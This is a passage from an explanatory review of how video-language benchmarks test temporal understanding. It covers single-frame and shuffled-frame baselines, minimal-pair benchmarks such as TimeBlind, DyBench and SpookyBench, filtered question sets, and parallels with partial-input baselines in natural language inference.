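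Yang and colleagues also built a test that one frame can't solve, VSI-Super Recall. Annotators insert an out-of-place object, such as a teddy bear, into four frames of a room tour, which then becomes part of a video up to four hours long. The model has to recall the places where the object appeared, in order. The upgraded Cambrian-1 scored 19.7% with the middle frame and 22.7% with 32 frames, both below the 25% expected from chance. *Solving Spatial Supersensing Without Spatial Supersensing* (2025) then reported almost perfect results using an image encoder that processes each frame on its own, with no video model and no long-term memory. The task requires many frames because the object could be in any of them, but it doesn't require a model to build up a picture of the space over time. A large loss from using one frame would therefore be evidence that the model needs to see more of the video,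 not that it needs to reason about space.

A model may also miss information that is in the frames it receives. In *Improving Spatial-Temporal Reasoning in Video-Language Models with Structured Video Prompting*, Mohammadian (2026) drew a numbered grid on every frame and added a strip below it with the frame's number, leaving the scene and the question unchanged. On 400 questions from MMSI-Video-Bench, a test of spatial reasoning in video, Qwen2.5-VL-7B improved from 28.25% to 33.25%, or 20 more right answers, and InternVL3.5-8B from 31.75% to 34.00%. The original frames already contained the evidence for at least some of these extra answers, unless the gain is due to chance, which is possible with so few questions. Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy on planning and prediction did not change.

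## How can a test be built that one frame cannot pass?

Models given a single frame have often answered questions that the designers of temporal benchmarks thought required the whole clip. To prevent this, designers can build the test so that no single frame contains the answer. The usual method is the minimal pair, two videos that show the same things and differ only in how they unfold, so that the same question has a different correct answer for each.

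Suppose someone films a cook twice from the same spot, once stirring and once holding the spoon still in the pan, and a model is asked whether the cook is stirring in each clip. Every frame of either clip shows a spoon in a pan, so a model that answers from one frame has the same evidence both times and gives the same answer. That answer is right for one clip and wrong for the other. The model's accuracy is 50%, but its pair accuracy, the share of pairs in which it gets both videos right, is zero.

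A model with some randomness in its output can pass by luck. If it says yes with probability *p* whichever clip the frame comes from, it passes the pair with probability *p*(1 − *p*), which is at most 25% regardless of its background knowledge. The 25% limit also holds when there are more than two options, and a model that guesses evenly among *k* options passes one pair in *k*² on average.

Adding a second question, such as whether the cook is holding the spoon still, makes it harder to pass by luck. The model must now give four right answers (yes and no for one clip, no and yes for the other), and guessing achieves this 1 time in 16, or 6.25%. That is also the most a single-frame model can reach if its four answers are independent. If its two answers about a clip depend on each other, for example because both come from the same random frame, the maximum returns to 25%.

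### TimeBlind

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *TimeBlind*, built 600 sets of two videos and two questions. The videos in a set differ in what happens (a door opens or closes), in how it happens (quickly or slowly, gently or forcefully) or in how events relate (which of two button presses turned off the light). The team built the sets in three steps:

1. GPT-5 wrote two descriptions of a scene that differ in one temporal respect, and two questions whose answers flip between them.
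2. The team found or made matching videos. Ten people filmed 57.7% of them, keeping the props, setting and camera angle the same within a pair. Another 24.0% came from the internet and 18.3% from simulation software.
3. Two reviewers checked each set, and the team kept it only if both approved every combination of video and question.

Four other people then answered all the questions between them. Each saw one video and one question at a time, and the four combinations in a set went to different people, so nobody could compare the two clips. All four answers were correct in 98.2% of sets.

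The table gives GPT-5's results in percent, with the video sampled at one frame per second.

| Input | Single answers right | Both questions right for one video | Same question right for both videos | All four right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 50.0 | 25.0 | 25.0 | 6.3 |
| Text-only | 47.3 | 26.6 | 9.4 | 1.5 |
| One random frame | 52.2 | 32.3 | 14.8 | 4.5 |
| Shuffled video | 49.6 | 23.2 | 10.7 | 3.0 |
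| Full video | 77.3 | 67.2 | 58.5 | 46.3 |

The single-frame row shows how a model behaves when it answers from appearance. GPT-5's two answers about the same video were consistent with each other slightly more often than chance, but it rarely changed its answer between the two videos. Shuffled frames did no better than one frame, so nearly all of the 42-point gain from using multiple frames depended on frame order.

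Li and colleagues read the gap between 77.3% accuracy on single answers and 46.3% on full sets of four as a sign that shortcuts often produce the right answers. The gap alone doesn't show that, because a model that used no shortcuts and made independent mistakes on 22.7% of its answers would get all four right in only 36% of sets (0.773⁴). GPT-5 fell to chance without the ordered video, which is stronger evidence that shortcuts aren't useful on this benchmark.

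Sampling the videos more densely helped up to a point. The table gives the percentage of sets with all four answers right.

| Frames per second | GPT-5 | Gemini 3 Pro | Qwen3-VL-235B | Molmo2-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 46.3 | 48.2 | 25.8 | 31.2 |
| 5 | 51.0 | 56.2 | 35.0 | 31.7 |
| 10 | 49.3 | 49.7 | 26.5 | 29.2 |

The videos average 8.5 seconds, so one frame per second gives about eight frames, which may be too few to tell a gentle push from a forceful one. But all four models did worse at ten frames per second than at five. With a fixed number of frames, GPT-5 scored 49.2% with 8, 50.8% with 16 and 48.3% with 32, differences that could easily be noise with 600 sets. On a sample of the sets, turning on step-by-step reasoning raised GPT-5's score by 3.3 points and Qwen3-VL-235B's by 10.5.

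Later scores for the benchmark come from *Learning Spatiotemporal Sensitivity in Video LLMs via Counterfactual Reinforcement Learning* (Du, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which used a different set-up and gave every model 32 evenly spaced frames. Gemini 3.1 Pro got 45.5% of sets right and GPT-5.1 got 27.0%, well below the older GPT-5. Qwen3-VL-8B got 27.8%, up from 19.7% in the original test. Differences in prompts, frames and reasoning settings may account for much of this, so the two groups of scores don't show whether newer models have improved. Both groups predate the models that reached 87% on TVBench in November 2026.

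### DyBench

Du and colleagues also built a larger benchmark, DyBench, with 1,507 pairs. They made most of the second videos by editing the first, in three ways:

- For reversible actions, such as a flower opening or closing, they played the clip backwards.
- For questions about the direction of movement, they mirrored the clip and sometimes also reversed it.
- For the order of two events, they joined the same two pieces of video in opposite orders.

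Each pair has one question, with two to four options depending on the task. A model that guessed at random would pass 13.3% of pairs. The table gives pair accuracy in percent.

| Model | Text-only | One random frame | Shuffled video | Full video |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 2.6 | 5.1 | 3.0 | 44.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.1 | 6.8 | 7.7 | 71.7 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.4 | 7.2 | 10.2 | 50.4 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 42.8% of single questions correctly without any picture, against 35.1% for guessing, perhaps because it could rule out an implausible option. This helps little with a pair, since the two videos need different answers. Text-only pair accuracy isn't exactly zero because the answer options sometimes appear in a different order for the second video, which can change a model's choice.

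The overall scores average over large differences between the tasks. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed 92.3% of the pairs about reversible actions and 84.3% of those about event order, but only 36.8% of those about direction. GPT-5.1 passed 9.6% of the direction pairs, where guessing gives 6.3%. The main results include no human score, so it isn't clear how much of this weakness comes from clips whose direction is hard for people to name.

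Models also did better on the original videos than on the edited ones. GPT-5.1 got 76.7% of the originals right and 63.7% of all videos, which implies about 51% for the edited half. That fits Rahman's finding that models often describe a reversed clip as if it were playing forwards.

#### Training on altered videos

The training method introduced with DyBench, Counterfactual Relational Policy Optimization (CRPO), applies the idea of a pair to training. It is a form of reinforcement learning, in which a model produces several answers and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. CRPO works as follows:

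1. A language model reads each training question and its answer, without the video, and predicts whether the right answer would change if someone mirrored the clip or played it backwards.
2. The software makes an altered copy of the clip. For a question about which event came first, it reverses the clip. For a question about the colour of a cup, either change will do, because the answer should stay the same.
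3. The model answers the question eight times for the original and eight times for the copy.
4. Answers about the original earn a reward if they are right. Answers about the copy earn one if they differ from the original right answer when it should change, or match it when it shouldn't.
5. Rewarded answers about one clip earn a bonus that grows with the model's success on the other.

The method is easy to apply because nobody has to work out the right answer for the altered copy, but the signal is weak because any different answer earns the reward. The right answer may be missing from the options after the change, so the researchers add "None of the above" during training.

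For Qwen3-VL-8B, CRPO raised pair accuracy on DyBench from 50.4% to 58.1% and the share of TimeBlind sets with four right answers from 27.8% to 36.0%. Ordinary reinforcement learning on the same data reached 52.4% and 30.5%. Part of the DyBench gain could come from practice with reversed clips, which appear in both training and test. The TimeBlind gain is better evidence, because people filmed most of those pairs. The rise from 59.7% to 70.5% on DyBench's event-order pairs is also better evidence, because the training never rearranged pieces of video. DyBench's direction pairs improved by only 1.6 points.

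### Pairs from existing footage

*A Shortcut-aware Video-QA Benchmark for Physical Understanding via Minimal Video Pairs* (Krojer, Komeili and colleagues, 2025) presents a far larger benchmark, Minimal Video Pairs, with 55,000 questions. Its videos come from nine sources, including first-person recordings, footage of robots and tests of intuitive physics. According to Meta FAIR's *Leaderboard*, which tracks scores on a subset of about 5,000 questions, software paired the videos automatically.

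A model has to give opposite answers to the same question about the two videos in a pair, so guessing passes 25% of pairs. Krojer and colleagues found that people passed 92.9% and the best open model 40.2%, or 91% and 20% after adjusting for chance. People did somewhat worse than on TimeBlind, where two reviewers had approved every set, possibly because some of the automatic pairs are less clear.

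*V-JEPA-LM* (2026) includes the benchmark's pair accuracy among twelve scores for comparing new video models with the Qwen3-VL family. *How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?* (2026) turns the benchmark's questions into judgements of whether a clip is physically plausible, so that researchers can test a video encoder without attaching a language model. If a language model were trained on top, the score would no longer measure only what the encoder had captured.

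### Frames of pure noise

If two videos contain the same frames in a different order, a model given one random frame cannot tell them apart. But the first frame of a DyBench clip made of two joined events shows which event came first, so a model given that frame could get both videos right. Du and colleagues tested only random frames, which would rarely reveal this weakness. For a test to work whichever frame is chosen, the two videos must look alike at every moment, as those of the stirring spoon and the still spoon do.

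*Time Blindness* (Upadhyay, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025) introduces SpookyBench, a benchmark in which single frames contain no information about the answer. Every frame looks like random black and white speckle. To hide a word, the software moves the speckles inside the letters one way and those outside the other way, so a viewer sees the word only while the video plays. The 451 videos hide words, objects and moving scenes. The model must name what it sees instead of picking an option, so lucky guesses are very unlikely.

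Six people averaged 98.0%. Every model scored 0%, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-VL-8B, which a later version of the paper added. Part of that failure may come from sampling. People also scored 0% when the videos played at 1 frame per second, 12.8% at 5, 59.4% at 10 and about 95% at 20 or more, so a model that samples one frame per second has no more chance than a person would at that rate. Sampling can't explain all the zeros, because four of the models scored 0% at every rate up to 30 frames per second.

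Upadhyay and colleagues conclude that current designs are fundamentally unable to extract this kind of information. Two models still scored 0% after training on 400 of the videos, though that is a small training set for a new skill. When the researchers used a standard optical-flow program to compute the boundaries between moving regions and drew them on the frames, GPT-4o reached 59.1% and Qwen2-VL-7B 51.5%. The models could read the shapes once the boundaries were drawn, so the difficulty lay in extracting the motion. A model that can run code on the video might compute the same boundaries itself.

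A model can't pass SpookyBench with a single frame, but the benchmark doesn't test frame order. If the video plays backwards, the letters and the background still move in opposite directions, so the same word appears. SpookyBench tests whether a model can detect motion by comparing frames, but gives little evidence of whether the model can follow a sequence of events.

### Keeping only the questions that models fail

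Designers can also start from existing questions and discard those that a model can answer by a shortcut. Song and colleagues did this after their audit of 115 benchmarks. Qwen3-VL-8B attempted each question from the text, from the options alone and from a single frame, and the team removed any question it got right. They then removed those that the smaller Qwen3-VL-2B answered from 32 frames, either in order or shuffled. They ranked the remaining questions by how well they had withstood these attempts, and Claude Opus 5 checked the official answers to the 3,000 hardest against the frames. The final set, Video-Index, has 840 questions, with 210 in each of four categories: perception, time, space and physics, and reasoning and knowledge.

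The attacks removed 76% of the distinct questions, but not all of those had a shortcut. A model that guesses at random each time gets a four-option question wrong five times in a row with probability 0.75⁵, or 24%, so five rounds of guessing would also remove 76%. Real models repeat their guesses and the number of options varies, so luck probably explains fewer of the removals, but the filter did discard some questions that needed the video. It also removed questions that the smaller model answered by using the ordered frames, which makes the set harder without making it a better test of temporal understanding.

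The table gives accuracy on Video-Index in percent. Models with tools can cut, zoom and search the video before answering.

| Model | Text-only | Video |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 1.4 | 9.5 |
| Molmo2-8B | 4.8 | 19.0 |
| Claude Opus 5, fixed frames | 21.3 | 56.8 |
| Claude Opus 5, with tools | 24.9 | 70.6 |
| GPT-6 Astra, with tools | 18.7 | 79.3 |
| People | 17.5 | 55.0 |

Qwen3-VL-8B scored 1.4% from text alone, far below what people score without the video, because the team had deleted the questions that this model answered from text. This selection probably lowered its score with the video too. Song and colleagues left the model out when they compared how Video-Index and other benchmarks rank models, and they acknowledge that filtering with one family of models can be unfair to that family. The same problem affected the hard subset of NExT-QA that Buch and colleagues picked with their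 own probe, and the EgoTempo questions that were filtered with Gemini.

Claude Opus 5's role as answer checker may have the opposite effect. The answers needed checking because a question with a wrong official answer also defeats every attacker. But Claude Opus 5 is also one of the models under test, and its check may have favoured questions it could understand.

Filtering also gives a weaker guarantee than a well-made pair, because it shows only that Qwen3-VL-8B failed with one frame. A stronger model might find a clue in the same still. Song and colleagues say that the questions are resistant only to the attacks they tried. A low score is also harder to interpret than on TimeBlind, because people get only 55% of the filtered questions right. Some questions may require specialist knowledge or very careful viewing rather than a grasp of how events unfold.

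### The price of control

The control that makes minimal pairs reliable also makes them less like the videos people usually want a model to understand. Three quarters of TimeBlind's videos are staged or simulated, and the clips are short. GRIP-V's simulated clips allow tighter control but are even less like everyday footage. Li and colleagues compared TimeBlind scores by video source. Gemini 3 Pro got 47.9% of sets right with internet videos, 48.6% with filmed ones and 47.3% with simulations. GPT-5 got 49.3% with internet videos and 39.1% with simulations, but there are only about 110 simulated sets, so the difference could be due to chance. For these two models, at least, staging doesn't seem to have made the test much easier or harder. The comparison doesn't show how they would perform on longer, messier recordings.

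GPT-5 helped write TimeBlind and was also one of the models tested, which could have biased the results. On 50 extra sets written by people, GPT-5 scored 48.0%, close to its 46.3% on the main benchmark, and Gemini 3 Pro still scored slightly higher.

Pairs can also differ in unintended ways. If the cook leans forward only when stirring, one frame is enough to tell the clips apart. Li and colleagues checked for this by comparing CLIP embeddings averaged over each video. The average similarity within pairs was 0.971, where 1 means identical, and GPT-5 did about as well on the most similar 30% of pairs (45.6%) as on the least similar 30% (47.8%). But averaged embeddings could easily miss a difference as small as the angle of the cook's shoulders. The single-frame run is a better check, because a model that could use such a clue would have scored above chance, and GPT-5 didn't. A more capable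 model might still use a clue that GPT-5 didn't, so the check needs repeating with each new model.

Editing a clip keeps the setting and objects the same but introduces other differences between the original and the edited version. When DyBench's software mirrors a clip of a car driving to the right, every frame shows the car facing left. Cars mostly drive forwards, so one frame from either clip is a strong clue to the direction. The models' low single-frame scores suggest that this clue helped them little overall, though a combined score could hide a gain on the direction pairs.

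Reversing a clip avoids that problem, because both versions contain the same frames, but some actions look natural in either direction. *Which Way Does Time Flow?* (2025) criticises earlier benchmarks for reversing clips without measuring whether people could tell the difference, so that clips people find ambiguous count as failures by the model. Du and colleagues checked every DyBench pair by hand and discarded those with unclear answers. Such checking is slow. TimeBlind's reviewers needed 62 hours for 600 sets, and at that rate 55,000 pairs would take more than 5,000 hours.

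## What can a single-frame result not prove?

Most published single-frame scores come from ordinary benchmarks without minimal pairs, and people often conclude too much from them. A high score shows that the model can answer many of the questions without following the clip, but not that it answers them that way when it has the whole video.

Suppose a model must choose whether a cook is stirring, tasting, scraping or serving with a wooden spoon. Given one frame of the spoon in a pan, it picks stirring because that is the most likely option. Given the full clip, it might pick stirring for the same reason, or because the spoon moves between frames. Both answers are correct, so we can't tell from the scores whether the model used the motion.

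### The same debate about sentences

Researchers had this argument about text several years earlier. In natural language inference, a model decides whether a hypothesis follows from a premise, contradicts it or does neither. Models trained on the hypotheses alone did far better than chance, because the crowd workers who wrote the hypotheses chose words that revealed some of the labels. "Sleeping" and "cat", for example, appeared more often in contradictions. A test that withholds part of the input is called a partial-input baseline, and a single-frame run is the video version.

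Many people took these results to mean that models trained on both sentences ignored the premise. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) tested this with the language model RoBERTa in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*. On SNLI, a set of 570,000 sentence pairs, RoBERTa scored 70% when trained on only one sentence of each pair and 91% when trained on both.

They then picked examples that a model given only one sentence or a simple word-matching model had labeled correctly, and rewrote the premise so that the correct label changed. One hypothesis was that a little girl is riding her ox in a desert. The original premise contradicted this, since she was walking an ox in a green field. In the new premise, the ox carries her through the Sahara, so the hypothesis follows. A model that ignored the premise would give the same answer in both cases.

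The model trained on both sentences got about 73% of the edited SNLI examples right, averaged over six kinds of edit, and about 75% on a related task. Its accuracy was only 42% on examples whose label changed from "neither" to "follows", although Srikanth and Rudinger describe it as consistently above 70%. They conclude that a high partial-input score is a warning sign that a model might be ignoring the rest of the input, but doesn't prove that it is.

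Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals*, automated the check and got a more mixed result. They replaced the premise with one from an unrelated example, which almost always makes "neither" the right label, and counted how often the model changed its answer. Models changed 97% to 100% of their answers on the RTE dataset, but only 47% to 82% on MNLI. Partial-input scores were a poor guide to which models ignored part of the input. Reading-comprehension models changed over 95% of their answers, although models given only part of the input had done very well on the same data.

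Elazar and colleagues also tested questions about pictures. When they swapped the picture for an unrelated one, the vision-language model BLIP changed 65% of its answers. In a hand check of 25 swaps, the old answer was still correct in 4, mostly because the answer to a yes-or-no question was still no. Such cases could explain nearly half of the unchanged answers, but not the rest.

The equivalent check for video keeps the question and changes the clip. *Stress Tests REVEAL Fragile Temporal and Visual Grounding in Video-Language Models* (Sethuraman, Khosla and colleagues, 2026) rearranged cooking videos so that, for instance, the cook serves the food before cooking it, and also tested black frames and unrelated videos. Models often gave the answer the usual order of steps suggests, even when the video was blank. Some video models therefore do use this shortcut, but researchers had to change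 the video to show it. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026), about models that judge where an AI agent went wrong, does the reverse by moving only the clue and leaving the error in place, so any change in the answer must come from the clue.

### Why a low score doesn't clear a benchmark

A low single-frame score also doesn't prove that the questions need the video or that the benchmark has no shortcuts, though testers tend to treat it as proof of one or the other. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019) built two datasets to show why in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*.

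For the first, they copied each SNLI example three times, gave each copy a different label, and replaced the premise with that label. A model given only the hypothesis sees the same sentence with three different labels, so it can't beat chance. A model given both sentences can read the label from the premise.

A premise-only test would catch that trick, so the second dataset encodes the label in a pair of code words, one in each sentence. A and B together mean "follows", A and D mean "neither", and A and F mean "contradicts". Each code word appears with all three labels, so neither sentence alone helps predict the label, but the two together always determine it.

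Real data has milder versions of this. On SNLI, a model given only the hypothesis scored 70.1%. Adding one word from the premise, its last noun, raised accuracy to 74.6%, a gain equal to 15% of the examples the first model had failed. In one of those examples, the hypothesis was "The young boy is crying" and the added word was "camera". People in these captions tend to smile at cameras, so the model correctly predicted "contradicts" without the rest of the premise.

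Videos can contain shortcuts of this kind too. Suppose every clip where the salt goes in first contains a camera cut, and no pepper-first clip does. A single frame can't show a cut, so single-frame accuracy stays at chance, but a model trained on multiple frames from these clips could learn to detect the cut instead of the order of the ingredients. The risk is smaller for a model that hasn't trained on similar data, because it hasn't had a chance to learn the pattern.

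#### Unfamiliar input

Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber describe a partial-input baseline as a new model trained from scratch on the reduced input. Lei and colleagues did something close to this by training a video model on single frames. Most single-frame tests of current VLMs instead remove frames from the input of an already trained model. Elazar and colleagues explain that if the model's answers then change, we can't tell whether the change came from losing information the model needed or from input unlike anything in its training.

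This is why Rahman keeps the timestamp on a single frame, and why refusals can exaggerate the loss. A model trained on single frames avoids this problem, but it is a different model, so its score is evidence about the benchmark, not about the VLM under test.

#### Different models, different questions

A low score also applies only to the model that got it. Lee tested three models on 600 Video-MME questions, once with the video and once with a black screen. A typical model answered about 30% of the questions correctly only with the video, but just 10.3% of the questions showed this pattern for all three models. Results were fairly consistent across models for which types of question need the video, but much less so for which individual questions do (correlations of about 0.3).

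The benefit of extra frames varies between models. In *Moment-Video*, the benchmark of very brief events, Liu and colleagues compared one frame per second with eight, on clips short enough to fit within the frame limits. At eight, GPT-5.4 gained 14.7 points, Qwen3.5-27B gained half a point, and InternVL3.5-30B lost 2.5. Model rankings can also depend on how the videos are processed. Seed-2.0-Pro beat the Lite and Mini versions when the provider's own software handled the videos, but came last of the three when the testers gave each model up to 64 frames.

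#### What people can answer

Testing people on single frames would help show whether a model fails because it is weak or because the frame lacks the answer, but researchers rarely do this. Song and colleagues, for instance, tested people on Video-Index with the text alone and with the video, but not with a single frame. If people can answer from one frame, the question doesn't need the rest of the clip. But a model might be able to answer from one frame even when people can't. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber point out that people reason about examples one at a time, while models can pick up patterns that recur across a dataset.

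### Three reasons for no gain

As with the spatial and physical benchmarks, a model that scores the same with one frame as with the full video may not need the other frames, or may fail to use them. The questions may also be too hard for it in any condition. The table shows an apparent example of each, and one more model for comparison. Accuracy is in percent, and Lee used a black screen for the text-only run.

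| Benchmark and model | Text-only | One frame | Shuffled | Full video |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VAU-Bench, Qwen3-VL-8B | 95 | 94 | 96 | 98 |
| Video-MME, InternVL2.5-78B (compressed) | 45 | 45 | 45 | 45 |
| Video-MME, Qwen2.5-VL-72B (compressed) | 38 | 48 | 63 | 70 |
| MMSI-Video-Bench, Qwen3-VL-8B | 25 | 26 | 29 | 27 |

A single frame is enough to reach 96% of the full-video score on both VAU-Bench and MMSI-Video-Bench. On VAU-Bench, this is because the text contains nearly everything needed to answer. On Video-MME, InternVL2.5-78B's score stays flat as frames are added, but the cause is the model. Qwen2.5-VL-72B gains 22 points from the additional frames on the same questions.

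*MMSI-Video-Bench* (2025) is a multiple-choice test of spatial reasoning in video. In Song and colleagues' audit, Qwen3-VL-8B scored between 25% and 29% whether it received no picture, one frame, 32 frames, 128 frames, shuffled frames, either half of the clip, or frames at other resolutions. Guessing among four options would give 25%. A separate run in the same audit scored 34% with 8 frames, 28% with 32 and 25% with 128, so more frames didn't help there either.

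These numbers are almost no evidence of whether the questions need the video. The model can hardly answer the questions at all, so the closeness of the two scores, 26% and 27%, doesn't show that one frame is enough. The benchmark also includes results for people, which show whether the questions have findable answers. In another version of the test, each model gets every frame the question writers used, so sparse sampling can't be the cause of a low score.

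The same ambiguity affects individual questions. Lee divided the Video-MME questions into those that models got right only with the video (31%), right both with and without it (30%), wrong both times (32%), and right only without it (6% to 7%). His claim that 70% are answerable regardless of the visual input includes the 32% that models got wrong both times, and we don't know whether those questions need the video.

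A benchmark can also look as if it doesn't need the video because an older model fails to use it. On the 100 Video-MME questions labelled "temporal reasoning", Qwen2-VL-7B did one point worse with the video than with a black screen, at both half a frame and two frames per second. Its successor, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, did 23 points better with the video at the lower rate and 29 points better at the higher one.

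A model can get the same total score in two runs but answer different questions correctly. On IntPhys 2, a test of intuitive physics, Song and colleagues found scores near chance both with and without the video. Yet a text-only run correctly answered 88% of the questions that the video run got wrong, compared with 21% across the whole audit. Testers can find such cases by comparing answers question by question.

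### Confidence doesn't show that the frames were enough

A model's confidence in its answer after seeing one frame may not show that one frame was enough. *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (Ortiz, 2026) studied systems that abstain, meaning they decline to answer when the model's confidence is low. The test used Gemini 2.0 Flash on 300 five-option questions from NExT-QA.

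In the main condition, the model got up to 18 frames. In the others, it got six frames from the whole clip, the first half, or the second half. Ortiz measured confidence as the probability the model gave to its chosen option. All figures are percentages.

| Input | Accuracy | Mean confidence | Median confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole clip, up to 18 frames | 82.4 | 87.1 | 97.0 |
| Whole clip, 6 frames | 81.3 | 87.6 | 97.4 |
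| First half, 6 frames | 77.3 | 86.1 | 96.1 |
| Second half, 6 frames | 78.7 | 87.2 | 97.9 |

Removing half the clip barely changed the model's confidence, and the median stayed above 96%. When asked to state its confidence, the model also gave a median of 0.9 with both 18 and 6 frames across the whole clip.

Ortiz concludes that the model's confidence does not reflect its uncertainty, and stresses that cutting the frames by two-thirds lowered confidence by less than 6%. But a small drop was reasonable, because confidence should follow the chance of being right, and accuracy fell by only about a point with six frames from the whole clip. The half-clip results are better evidence of a problem. Accuracy fell by 4 to 5 points and mean confidence by at most one, so the model's overconfidence grew from about 5 points to almost 9, which is not extreme.

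Ortiz didn't test single-frame input, and the result comes from one older model. Still, a tester who took a confident answer as a sign of sufficient evidence would not have noticed that half the clip was missing.

### The smallest set of runs

To support the claim that a model understands how events unfold in a set of clips, a tester needs four runs of the same model on pairs of clips in which the two clips have different correct answers. Sometimes the tester also needs a human score on the same test.

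| Result | What it adds |
|---|---|
| Full video: well above chance, with both clips in a pair right | The questions are within the model's reach, and its answers change with the clip |
| Text-only: near chance | The wording doesn't give away the answer |
| Single frame: near chance | No static shortcut that this model can use in that frame |
| Shuffled frames: well below the full video | The model needs the order, and not just the contents of the frames |
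| People: high accuracy with the full video | The questions are clear and the clips contain the answers |

The tester can skip the last row if the model does well with the full video, since that shows the questions can be answered. Without that row, a low full-video score is as hard to interpret as the one on MMSI-Video-Bench. The text-only run is worth keeping even when the single-frame score is near chance, because a misleading frame can push a model below its text-only score.

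Testing only one choice of frame per clip isn't quite enough, so a careful tester would try the first, middle and last frames separately. Differences between runs also need to be larger than the sampling error.

TimeBlind comes close to meeting all these conditions. GPT-5 got nearly half of the sets fully right with the ordered video and fewer than 5% in each of the other three runs. People got almost all of them right. These results are good evidence that GPT-5 used the order of events in many of these short clips, but they can't show whether it got that order from the pictures or from position numbers.

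Smaller claims need fewer runs. To show that a benchmark has a static shortcut, it is enough that one model scores much higher with one frame than with text alone and nearly as high as with the full video, provided the full-video score is high. To show that a model benefits from more frames, the full-video and single-frame runs are enough if the single frame is in a form the model was trained on. Neither result would show that the model follows events in order.
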